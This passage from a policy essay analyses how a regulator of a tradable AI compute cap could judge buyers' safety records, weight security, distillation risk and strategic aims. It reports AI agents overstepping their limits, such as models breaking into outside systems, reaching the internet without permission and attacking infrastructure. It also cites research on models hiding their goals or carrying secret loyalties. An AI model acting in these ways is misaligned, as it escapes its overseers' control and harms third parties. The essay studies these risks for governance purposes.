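Scores in the "safety frameworks" column are based on what developers have written about how they will handle dangerous models. The "current harms" scores are closer to a measure of behaviour, since they draw on four sets of safety benchmarks and on recorded incidents. Meta has published a framework, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not, and it scores higher than both on safety frameworks but lower than both on current harms. If current harms is the better guide, a regulator that graded documents alone would have ranked these three buyers in the wrong order.

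The column may not be much better. Meta lost marks over children's safety, and xAI lost marks because people used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. These harms are serious, but they may be weak evidence of whether a firm would lose control of an agent or help someone make a weapon. The column also covers privacy, watermarking and military work, and the reviewers regarded a pass on the benchmarks as "basic functionality".

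The overall score is less suitable still. It gives a developer's openness as much weight as its testing for dangerous capabilities, and one indicator records whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute says it cannot verify what companies claim and has trouble telling poor practice from poor disclosure, so a careful but secretive firm will score badly. The points also don't measure risk, so Anthropic's 2.66 against xAI's 0.65 doesn't mean that a unit of compute is four times as safe with Anthropic. Letter grades near a boundary are uncertain too. The institute's tables give OpenAI a C for its 2.28 points, while the accompanying text gives it a C+. That discrepancy matters little in a league table, but a firm would challenge it in court if its right to buy compute depended on the grade.

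The index is more convincing as a way of sorting developers into broad groups. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented tests, outside testers and rewards for people who report flaws. The reviewers found little or nothing to assess for the bottom few. The top three have identical grades for risk assessment, which give a regulator no good reason to prefer one of them to another. None of the nine had run trials of how much its flagship model helps people do harm, and almost none had its safety tests independently reviewed. A state or a new company that wanted to buy allowances would have no grade.

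Government tests could measure behaviour directly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute have both probed Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic notes that they work with other developers too. To compare buyers fairly, the testers would have to give every model the same tasks, tools, time and instructions. After the July break-in, OpenAI repeated that kind of test and found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT customers get. A gap that wide between set-ups at one company could easily hide a difference between companies. The assessor would want results from both set-ups for each buyer, and should give more weight to the one the buyer uses on its research machines if it plans to use its allowances there.

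### Reputation after the summer of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI would have been two of the easiest buyers to approve based on reputation. They ranked first and second in the index published in July, and by the end of that month both had disclosed break-ins by their own models.

This doesn't show that the highest-ranked developers are the least safe. The number of incidents the public hears about depends on how many happen, what share the developer finds and what share of those it reports. Suppose one firm has four incidents, finds three and reports them all, while another has ten, finds one and reports it. The second firm would look safer even though it is more dangerous. Meta has also said since July that its models hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios. Developers that have announced nothing may have had no incidents, or may not have done a search on the scale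 of 141,006 runs to find them. The summer's incidents do show that a developer can rank at the top of the table and still have serious gaps in containment and monitoring, so a regulator could not safely exempt the top-ranked developers from inspection.

Written promises have been no better a guide. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its actions under the new policy depend partly on its competitors. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their commitments to pause. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it.

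Yet within weeks two of these companies did pause some of their training, OpenAI for two weeks and Anthropic for several (Nolan 2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. In late August it was still delaying the release of its Astra model while it re-evaluated its safety practices, according to Axios. The firms were thus pausing more than before, although they now promised less about pausing. An assessor should give more weight to what a buyer has stopped, and what it gave up by doing so, than to what it has promised to stop. But the training pauses followed public failures, and each company decided for itself what to pause and when to resume, so the pauses are weak evidence of what either would do if only its own staff knew of the danger.

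Under a tradable cap, a firm that stops training can sell its spare allowances, which makes caution cheaper but moves the compute to the buyer. By the formula for a trade, total risk falls only if the buyer is less risky than the seller would have been had it kept training.

### Who could do the auditing

OpenAI's failure led to the most thorough outside inquiry of the year, but the inquiry's scope was narrow. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They received about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and they took no payment. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). Among other things, the agreement did not cover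 how well the safeguards worked or whether the planned repairs would be effective, according to Greenblatt's summary under the same title (2026).

A compute regulator would want to know those things. METR has since called for investigations that trace misbehaviour back to the training that caused it and check whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder reports that METR accepts a full inquiry might take weeks or months. That is too slow to do before every sale, but quick enough for a periodic review of each buyer.

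A second difficulty is that some developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, pay their outside testers, which the Future of Life Institute counts against the testers' independence. Government institutes don't need the fee, but they can still have accidents of their own. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's three earlier break-ins happened in an environment run by a contractor. Anyone who audits by testing dangerous abilities needs containment at least as good as the buyer's.

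An Illinois law, SB 315, will require audits from 2028. A compute market that opened sooner would need its own audit rules, as would any market open to foreign states and firms, since state law would not bind many of the buyers. The simplest rule would be for the regulator to choose the auditor, set the scope and charge the buyer. This would avoid a weakness of OpenAI's inquiry, which had good investigators and wide access to records but let the company under investigation choose the questions.

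### How long an approval should last

Evidence about a developer's safety goes out of date within months. xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic publishes a report on the risks from its models every three to six months, and the August edition revealed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. In that edition, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models to "low", up from "very low" in February. An approval based on the February estimate would have been out of date by August, so six months looks like the longest an approval should last for any buyer that is training new models.

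A short approval term would not be enough. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than two months after staff first saw one of them reach the internet without permission. A six-month approval granted in early May would have run until November. The regulator therefore also needs to name events that immediately reopen an approval. One is the buyer developing a model clearly more capable than any the auditor has tested, whether or not the buyer plans to release it. The buyer should also have to notify the regulator if an agent escapes its limits, or if the buyer weakens its written policy or switches off monitoring or filters for any group of users. A buyer that pauses training for safety reasons should show what has changed before it buys more compute.

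These rules could backfire if a buyer automatically lost its approval after an incident was reported. Anthropic found its break-ins because it chose to look, and a buyer that could lose its supply of compute might choose not to. The regulator could require buyers to search for incidents and suspend only those that hid one or failed to look. A buyer that reported promptly would keep its approval during the review, unless the incident suggested that giving it more compute would be immediately dangerous.

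## Checking how well a buyer protects its model weights

A careful buyer can still endanger other people if someone steals its models. Training produces a set of numbers, the model weights, and whoever copies them can run the model without holding an allowance for the compute that went into it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) found that a thief needs only two other things: the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights, and enough compute to run the model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), so $1 million would have bought a thief at least 150 billion words or so. Retraining a stolen model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes additional compute, but far less than building one.

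Emissions trading has no counterpart to the theft of model weights. A stolen carbon allowance still covers only one ton, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place. Two parties can then use the product of one training run, though the regulator has approved only one of them. If the cap also covers running models, the thief needs allowances to run the stolen model only if they are inside the market.

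### What theft adds to risk per unit

A holder's risk per unit therefore has two parts:

r = u + p × h,

where u is the expected harm from the holder's own use, p the chance that someone steals the model, and h the harm per unit of compute if they do. Suppose h is 8 for all three firms in the invented example.

| | Own use (u) | Chance of theft (p) | Risk from theft (p × 8) | Risk per unit (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
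| A | 0.6 | 5% | 0.4 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 15% | 1.2 | 2 |
| C | 1.0 | 50% | 4.0 | 5 |

Weak security accounts for four-fifths of C's risk. Matching A's security alone would cut C's risk per unit from 5 to 1.4, while matching A in everything except security would cut it only to 4.6.

Suppose C pays 2 per unit for the security upgrade. The upgrade reduces the risk to other people by 3.6 per unit, so it is worth more than it costs. A unit would then be worth 10 to C instead of 12, which is still more than the 9 it is worth to A. If C bought 20 units from A, total risk would rise by 8 instead of 80, and the two firms together would gain 20.

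But C might refuse to upgrade if the regulator made this a condition of buying. It would also have to protect the 30 units it already holds, at a cost of 60, and could gain at most 20 from the purchase, so it would do better to buy nothing and stay insecure. The regulator therefore has to require adequate security from every holder, including those that never trade.

The formula treats all thieves alike, but a criminal gang and a foreign intelligence service have different chances of success and would do different amounts of harm. A fuller version adds up p × h for each kind of thief. If no buyer can keep out the best state hackers, and the buyers' models are equally dangerous, the risk from those hackers is the same for every buyer, so a trade doesn't change it.

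### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 methods of attack, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to which attackers each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
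| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
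| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network |

Strong security in one area does not make up for a gap in another. A developer can guard its main servers well and still lose the weights if someone steals a forgotten second copy. SL2 does not cover insiders, who the experts agreed are a serious risk, so the step from SL2 to SL3 is important.

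The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and disagreed about details of SL3. On the top two levels, some thought SL3's measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND offers its lists as a rough guide and says they are not a complete standard. It gives no probabilities, so a regulator that wanted a number for p would have to estimate it.

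### Where developers stood in 2026

No company met SL3 in 2024, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The following year, Anthropic introduced AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), protections meant to keep weights from attackers other than states. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own label and is separate from RAND's SL3. According to a security blogger's summary of the company's August 2026 risk report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), ASL-3 covers criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several unknown software flaws. SL3 does include insiders, so the protection Anthropic claims may fall short of SL3 there.

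Anthropic says that neither it nor any other frontier developer can stop the attackers it leaves out. This is believable as an admission about itself, but it is weaker evidence about competitors, whose systems Anthropic presumably hasn't inspected. The leader of the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit working on the highest security level, pointed out in a talk titled *Security* that developers don't publish their actual security levels.

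Outside checks are also lacking. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so when The Next Web covered the August report. On this evidence, a regulator could reasonably have required SL3 of large buyers in 2026, though it would have had to verify their claims. Requiring SL5 would probably have ruled out every buyer.

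Anthropic also expects weights to become harder to protect, partly because it is adding compute from several providers whose security is uneven. A buyer of allowances would often do the same, so the purchase itself could raise the chance of theft. The assessor therefore has to inspect the sites where the buyer plans to use its new allowances, including any it rents. In October 2026, Anthropic added physical security at data centres to a list of improvements, and it aims to finish a "strong majority" of them by July 2027.

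### Progress towards the highest level

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force published a first draft of an SL5 standard in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes a state-backed attack equivalent to 1,000 people working for years, with up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029, developers will be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

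In their design, the developer's network has no connection to the outside world. Within it, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, where only approved and signed software can run. A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave is meant to prevent theft even if every other defence fails. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the limit is 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need more than seven months of the link's full capacity to copy them. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

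The limit would also slow down the developer. Training one model across several sites involves moving large amounts of data between them, and the draft requires anything above the limit to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make such training infeasible. They are also unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. Current AI chips fall short too, partly because their makers' security designs don't account for physical attacks.

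Anthropic's work suggests that isolation is difficult but not hopeless. In May 2026, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security, mostly to measure how much this would reduce productivity, and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. But it had not given the prototypes equally strong physical security, so they are still well short of SL5.

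### What an assessor can verify

An assessor can check how many copies of the weights exist, who can reach them and whether two people must approve access. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most. The assessor also needs the buyer's confidential documents, because public reports sensibly leave out weaknesses that thieves could exploit, and a regulator can't approve a buyer on those reports alone. For example, Anthropic's August report lists ten security controls, but the public version leaves out caveats on six of them without saying which six.

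The best test of such controls is to hire a team to try to steal the weights, or a dummy file of the same size. At SL3, RAND recommends a well-funded, elite outside team with access to the system's design and code. Any successful break-in exposes a flaw for the buyer to fix. If the team fails, the assessor learns that the system can withstand that team and budget. This is useful evidence that it could stop criminals, but much weaker evidence that it could stop a state with a thousand specialists.

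Assessors also lack a settled standard. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that existing standards rarely deal adequately with the stray signals that equipment gives off, except at classified sites. It also warned that ordinary monitoring tools may not cope with the volume of data in AI systems. In September 2026, the US standards institute, NIST, was still taking comments on its draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). The agenda for a July workshop at NIST (2026) included a RAND standard for SL3, so assessors may soon have a firmer basis for testing that level.

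A regulator can still ask for security before a perfect standard exists. Belfield proposed that governments allow only developers that submit to oversight to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips, and American export rules have attached security conditions to some chip sales. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes mandatory information security audits for any model above a compute threshold, with a network of government AI safety institutes in charge.

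As with safety incidents, a clean record should count for little. Many officials and other national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Suppose a regulator thinks a firm is equally likely to be as secure as A or as insecure as C, and the public hears of one theft in ten. A firm like A will have a clean record 99.5 per cent of the time, and a firm like C 95 per cent. A clean record should therefore lower the regulator's estimate of the chance that the firm is like C from 50 to 49 per cent.

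Research methods are even harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A rival that learns how to train a model more efficiently can do more with its own allowances, even if it never gets the weights.

### Copying a model through its outputs

Someone can also copy many of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs, such as its answers and displayed reasoning. RAND counts this among the ways to steal a model. The developer still needs a starting model and compute to train it. If the developer is part of the market, it may therefore have to buy allowances, which would give the regulator a chance to examine the developer.

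Distillation may not need many outputs. Anthropic defines a successful distillation attack as one that collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and makes the copier's model better at high-risk work in coding, hacking or biology. According to ai.rud.is, the company defends against this by showing only summaries of its model's reasoning and having a smaller model paraphrase much of the text that the main model writes between its actions. When Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on its transcripts, they clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. In August 2026 the defences protected only one model, Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic described them as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

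Suppose any firm selling access to its model faces a 25 per cent chance of distillation, and the copy does half as much harm as stolen weights, or 4 per unit. This adds 1 to every seller's risk per unit. A's risk rises from 1 to 2, and even perfect protection of its weights would reduce it only to 1.6. Better defences against distillation could also make the weights a more attractive target, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a thief would have fewer easy alternatives.

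A developer could largely avoid distillation by using its model only for its own research, which is the main case Thiergart and colleagues have in mind for SL5. But that would deprive customers of the model, and the regulator would have to weigh that loss against the lower risk.

### Developers that publish their weights

Some developers release their weights for anyone to download. RAND notes that guarding particular copies is then pointless. Failing these developers on a security test designed for secret models would be unfair. In the formula, p is 1 because the developer chose to release the weights, so risk per unit becomes u + h. The assessor should therefore ask how much harm the model could do once everyone has it.

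The answer may be very little. An open developer with the same u as A, 0.6, would be no riskier than A if its model had an h of 0.4, and much safer than C, which keeps its weights secret but guards them badly. But if its model had an h of 8, its risk per unit would be 8.6, the highest in the example.

The value of h can differ between a published model and a stolen one. Publication gives more wrongdoers access than a single theft would, but it also lets researchers look for flaws and defenders use the model to protect themselves. The danger added by a theft also depends on what people can already download. The blogger at ai.rud.is thinks that Z.ai's freely available GLM 5.3 is as capable as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only. If so, stealing Mythos 5 would add little danger. But he gives no test results for this claim, and a regulator should compare the two models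 on dangerous tasks before relying on it.

A developer can't recall weights that other people have downloaded, so these tests have to come before publication. Testers should also retrain the model to remove its refusals, since anyone with the weights could do that. A regulator could let an open developer buy compute on condition that each model passes these tests before release. Until then, the developer has to guard the weights as closely as any other buyer has to, in case the tests show that it should not publish them.

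## Judging a buyer's strategic aims

A buyer that tests its models thoroughly and guards their weights closely can still endanger other people through what it wants to do with those models. Good safety work may make a buyer with hostile aims more dangerous, because its models will do what it tells them.

### Harm from a holder that stays in control

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make this argument about states in *Superintelligence Strategy*. A state that races to build superintelligence may lose control of it and endanger everyone. If it keeps control, it still threatens its rivals' survival, because its lead could become a strategic monopoly that no other state can resist. It could then build new weapons or coerce its rivals. Rivals can't be sure that the leader's intentions are peaceful, so they feel pressure to race too.

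Rival states may also try to stop the leader. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect threatened states to sabotage a rival's AI projects, and they call the resulting stand-off "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea against critics, arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival made its lead insurmountable. This is a prediction about a situation no government has yet faced. If it is right, a large sale of compute could do harm before the buyer uses any of it, because a frightened rival might attack the buyer's data centres or cut its own safeguards to catch up.

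Firms and their leaders can have dangerous aims too. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. It considers heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to do so. Even a dictator now depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who may refuse to cooperate, but AI could replace them. The paper cites an estimate that the largest AI company will have about 10²³ FLOP per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, so if AI used compute as efficiently as the brain, that company could run 1 million to 10 billion artificial workers.

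A leader could make such a workforce loyal to one person, or a company's head could build hidden loyalties into systems that an army later buys. Researchers have shown on a small scale that a model can conceal its real goals until it has a chance to act on them. A leader could also keep the most capable systems from everyone else and use them to plan, hack and design weapons. Solving the technical problem of alignment would not prevent any of this, because someone could align the AI to themselves.

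Davidson and colleagues describe AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote, and they make no claim about how many people would attempt a coup. They think the most plausible culprit starts out wanting much less power than a coup would bring, so even an honest interview at the time of sale might reveal nothing.

They consider the danger of a coup much greater if one project is far ahead of the rest. Jensen and his co-authors, by contrast, find that a developer with a large enough lead can stop racing and spend freely on safety. Both could be right, since a big lead may reduce the risk of an accident and increase the risk of a coup. If so, a regulator that steered compute towards the most careful developer would lower the first risk but raise the second.

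### A seller whose buyers fear each other

When the concern is a buyer's strategic aims, a single figure for risk per unit of compute is no longer enough to describe the buyer, because the harm also depends on who suffers it. An American purchase might alarm Beijing and reassure Tokyo. Economists have studied sales in which each buyer cares who else might win.

*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) begins with Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that another country would get them. Both powers rewarded Ukraine for agreeing to give up its nuclear weapons. In 1994 the United States gave it $350 million towards dismantling them and the same amount in economic aid, and Russia is thought to have cancelled about $900 million of its debt.

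In their model, a seller owns one indivisible good. Buyer i gains πᵢ from owning it, and if i gets it, every other buyer j loses αᵢⱼ. This loss is the identity-dependent externality, and it can differ for every pair of buyers. The seller announces its rules and commits to them. The buyers then decide simultaneously whether to take part. The seller can't charge a buyer that stays out or force the good on it.

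A buyer that stays out of an ordinary auction loses nothing, but a compute buyer that stays out still suffers if a rival wins. Its outside option, meaning what it can expect if it refuses to buy, therefore depends on what the seller would do next. The seller gains most by making that option as bad as possible, so it threatens to sell to the rival the buyer fears most. Let wⱼ be the loss buyer j would then suffer, which Kodritsch (2011), in *Mechanism Design in the Presence of Externalities*, calls its "worst fear".

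Faced with this threat, every buyer takes part. The seller then works out the total gain from selling to each buyer, which is πᵢ minus the losses to everyone else. If the total is negative for all of them, it keeps the good and charges each buyer its worst fear, less a tiny discount. Otherwise it sells to the buyer k with the largest total, at a price of πₖ + wₖ. Each of the others pays wⱼ − αₖⱼ, the amount by which the actual sale hurts it less than its worst fear would have. Leaving out the discounts, the seller's revenue is

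R = w₁ + … + wₙ + max{0, maxᵢ(πᵢ − Σ αᵢⱼ)},

where the sum runs over all buyers j other than i. Jehiel and colleagues prove that no other rules can earn more.

Suppose two rivals, X and Y, want the same block of compute allowances. X values it at 3 and Y at 2, and each loses 12 if the other gets it.

| | Effect on X before payments | Effect on Y before payments | Most the seller can collect |
|---|---|---|---|
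| Seller keeps the block | 0 | 0 | 12 + 12 = 24 |
| X gets it | +3 | −12 | 3 + 12 = 15 |
| Y gets it | −12 | +2 | 2 + 12 = 14 |

In an ordinary auction, X would bid up to 15 and Y up to 14, mostly out of fear that the other would get the block. X would win at about 14 and end up 11 worse off than if the block had never been for sale. The formula gives a total gain of 3 − 12 = −9 from selling to X and 2 − 12 = −10 from selling to Y. Because both are negative, the seller earns most by keeping the block and collecting 24.

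A public regulator should not copy this scheme, which is close to a protection racket. But the calculation also shows that when rivals fear each other's compute more than they value their own, the regulator should sell to neither and set a lower cap, which would be best for everyone involved.

The seller might also not carry out its threat. If X refuses to pay, the seller is supposed to sell to Y, which would pay only 2 because it no longer fears a sale to X. X would then offer up to 12 to stop the sale, and the seller would be tempted to accept. The scheme therefore works only if the seller can commit itself in advance. According to *When and how to dismantle nuclear weapons* (Lu, 2006), a seller that is itself harmed by a sale may do best to destroy an unsold item, or threaten to. A regulator could cancel unsold allowances, which would assure both rivals that the block would not come up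 for sale again next year.

X and Y would do better if both refused to take part, since they would then pay nothing and lose nothing. But if Y stayed out, X could buy the block for slightly less than 3, its value to X, so each has a reason to break the boycott. Jehiel and colleagues show that buyers can usually beat the seller if they can pay each other to keep an agreement. Between states, such an agreement would be an arms control treaty.

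In a second version of the model, the seller no longer knows what each buyer would gain or what harm it would do. Only the buyer knows. A buyer's gain affects what it will pay, but the harm doesn't, because it falls on others. Jehiel and his co-authors prove that a buyer's chance of winning then cannot depend on the harm it reports, because buyers would report whatever helped them win. The seller therefore has to go by the average harm.

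They give an example with two buyers whose gains and harms are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The seller earns most by selling to the buyer with the higher gain, as long as that gain is above 0.75. A buyer that gains 0.8 and does harm of 1 can therefore win, while one that gains 0.7 and does harm of 0.1 cannot. If compute buyers are like this, no auction design will make them reveal their aims, and the regulator needs evidence from outside the market.

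### Buying allowances to deny them to a rival

How much X will pay depends on who it thinks would win otherwise. Suppose a hospital group, Z, also wants the block and values it at 10, and neither X nor Y fears Z having it. The auction takes sealed bids, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If X and Y each expect the other to bid high, they bid 15 and 14, and X wins at a price of 14. If each expects the other to bid low, they bid 3 and 2, and Z wins at a price of 3. In both cases, no bidder could do better by changing only its own bid.

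*Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2005) shows that auctions with such externalities can often end in more than one way. Here, the three bidders gain 10 in total before payments if Z wins and lose 9 if X wins, yet the price is nearly five times as high when X wins. A high price in a compute market might show only that two rivals are afraid of each other, whereas in a carbon market it shows that cutting emissions is expensive.

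Allies have a different problem when they face a common rival. Jehiel and Moldovanu describe two established firms that both want to keep out a newcomer. Suppose the newcomer would pay 5 for a block of allowances, and each established firm would lose 8 if the newcomer got them. Either firm could protect both by paying 5, but each would rather the other paid. If neither pays, the newcomer gets the allowances, although keeping it out would have cost the two firms 5 and saved them 16.

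A regulator could also get the incentives wrong. In an ordinary auction only the winner pays, so a regulator selling the block to X or Y would earn up to 15 from a sale and nothing otherwise. A finance ministry that needs money would want the sale despite the net harm of 9.

Buying allowances to deny them to a rival need not be harmful. If X buys the block and leaves it idle, Y loses nothing, and X has in effect retired it, as private citizens can do with sulfur allowances. But once X owns the block, it gains 3 by using it. Y would pay up to 12 to keep it idle, so they could make a deal if Y can check that X isn't using it. A regulator could help by letting holders cancel allowances permanently. A rule against hoarding would make matters worse by pushing X to use the block.

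### What resale changes

The 1996 model ends with the sale, but a holder of allowances could resell them. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999), in *Resale Markets and the Assignment of Property Rights*, study a good that owners can resell until a deadline, when the last owner must use it. In their model, nobody can make binding promises about later sales. An allowance that expires at the end of the year would be much like such a good.

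They find that the same party ends up using the good no matter who owned it first. This is the independence property again, but without a guarantee that the outcome is good. Their later survey gives an example with four firms.

| Owner | Own gain | Loss to the other three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Firm 2 | 10.1 | 4 | 6.1 |
| Firm 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Firm 4 | 7 | 1 | 6 |

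Firm 1 is the best owner for the group, but if there is time for a few rounds of trading, firm 2 always ends up with the good. If firm 1 has the good just before the deadline and sells it to firm 2, firm 1 gives up 6.5 and loses another 1 from firm 2's ownership, while firm 2 gains 10.1. Together, they are 2.6 better off. Firms 3 and 4 lose 3, but the sale doesn't require their consent.

Jehiel and Moldovanu find that if every firm could veto every sale, the good would end up with its best owner. They suggest allocating the good well at the start and then restricting resale. Their model covers only one good, and giving every holder a veto would halt trading in a market with hundreds of holders. A regulator that had to approve each trade could instead exercise one veto on behalf of everyone a sale might hurt.

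### Headquarters, ownership and military ties

To use a veto well, a regulator has to judge a buyer's aims, which it can't see. Those aims may also change when a firm gets a new owner or a country gets a new government. Regulators therefore use verifiable facts as proxies.

The simplest test of a buyer's strategic aims is the location of its headquarters. This test wrongly flags a company in a rival country that only designs drugs or translates documents. It misses a company that has moved its head office abroad but kept its staff in its home country, where the government still has a hold over them. It also misses a foreign buyer that operates through a local subsidiary.

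A regulator can identify the company behind a subsidiary by tracing ownership to the ultimate parent, as some American rules do. But the largest shareholder doesn't always control a company. A regulator that refuses any buyer with a foreign state among its investors will turn away firms in which a state fund owns a small stake and has no say. If it looks only for majority owners, it will miss a lender or dominant customer that can dictate terms, and a founder whose special shares carry most of the votes. A government may also be able to give orders to a company in which it owns no shares.

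Military ties are very common, which limits their value as evidence of a buyer's military aims. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A regulator that refused every buyer with such a contract would exclude much of the American AI industry, even where the contract covered logistics or network defence. It would still admit a firm that has no contract today but whose government could requisition its data centres in a crisis.

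Even a fairly accurate proxy test for hostile aims would stop mostly harmless buyers if hostile ones were rare. Suppose 5 buyers in 100 have hostile aims, and the test catches 4 of them along with a tenth of the other 95. It stops about 13 or 14 buyers, of whom 9 or 10 are harmless. A regulator might accept that if missing a single hostile buyer could be catastrophic, but it should investigate buyers that fail the test before permanently refusing them.

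These proxies are designed to find foreign enemies, so they are little use against a coup at home. If the head of a domestic AI company wanted to seize power, the company would still have a domestic headquarters, domestic owners and perhaps a defence contract. For this threat, it makes more sense to ask what the buyer's leaders could do without anyone else's agreement. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers disclose how they use their compute, share their most capable systems with several independent groups, and have their models audited for secret loyalties. Security should hold even against senior executives, whereas the security levels in the last section mostly concern thieves. An assessor can check these arrangements without guessing at anyone's motives. Davidson and colleagues designed them for democracies, and admit that a powerful leader could later remove many of them.

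### When two governments disagree about who is dangerous

Washington and Beijing would each regard the other's compute holders as the risky ones. When the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, it said that China used such technology to build advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to commit human rights abuses. China's foreign ministry replied that the United States was abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony.

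Suppose Washington puts the risk per unit at 1 for American holders and 5 for Chinese ones, while Beijing puts it at 5 for American holders and 1 for Chinese ones. An American firm then sells 20 units to a Chinese firm. Total risk rises by 80 on Washington's figures and falls by 80 on Beijing's. An international regulator could not settle this by averaging the two estimates, because every holder would then have a risk of 3 and the trade would look harmless, even though it had frightened one of the governments. That fear matters even if it is mistaken, just as X bids 15 because of what it expects from Y, whatever Y intends.

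### Why naval shares were not for sale

States that distrusted each other have agreed on a cap before. In 1922 five naval powers limited their capital ships, the large warships that then decided sea battles. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (HM Stationery Office, 1924) allowed 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Japan's limit was three-fifths of the American one, both for capital ships and for aircraft carriers.

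Kyoto's members could trade parts of their national totals, but the naval powers promised not to give, sell or otherwise transfer a warship to any foreign navy. The treaty doesn't explain the ban, but a sale could have changed the balance between the powers without changing their total tonnage. If France had sold Japan its entire 175,000 tons, the five-power total would still have been 1,715,000 tons, but Japan's share would have risen to 490,000 tons, or 93 per cent of the American figure instead of 60. France and Japan might both have been content with the price, but the United States would have lost the margin of safety it had signed the treaty to secure.

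The powers could still bargain over their shares at the conference. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, the United States gave up its right to fortify Guam, an American island in the western Pacific, in return for Japan's acceptance of the lower ratio. The treaty does freeze fortifications on Guam and many other Pacific islands. Each power could also refuse to sign, which gave it the kind of veto that protects outsiders in Jehiel and Moldovanu's model. A later sale of shares between two powers would not have needed the others' consent.

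A compute treaty could likewise fix each state's share and let firms trade only with others under the same government. This would preserve the balance between rivals but prevent every profitable trade between their firms, and each government would still have to watch for a domestic buyer that wanted too much power. Rivals would also look for ways around the limit. The naval treaty restricted the size of smaller warships but not their total tonnage, so the five powers could keep competing to build them. States with fixed shares of compute could similarly compete to find more efficient training methods.

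## How buyers of AI chips and nuclear fuel are screened today

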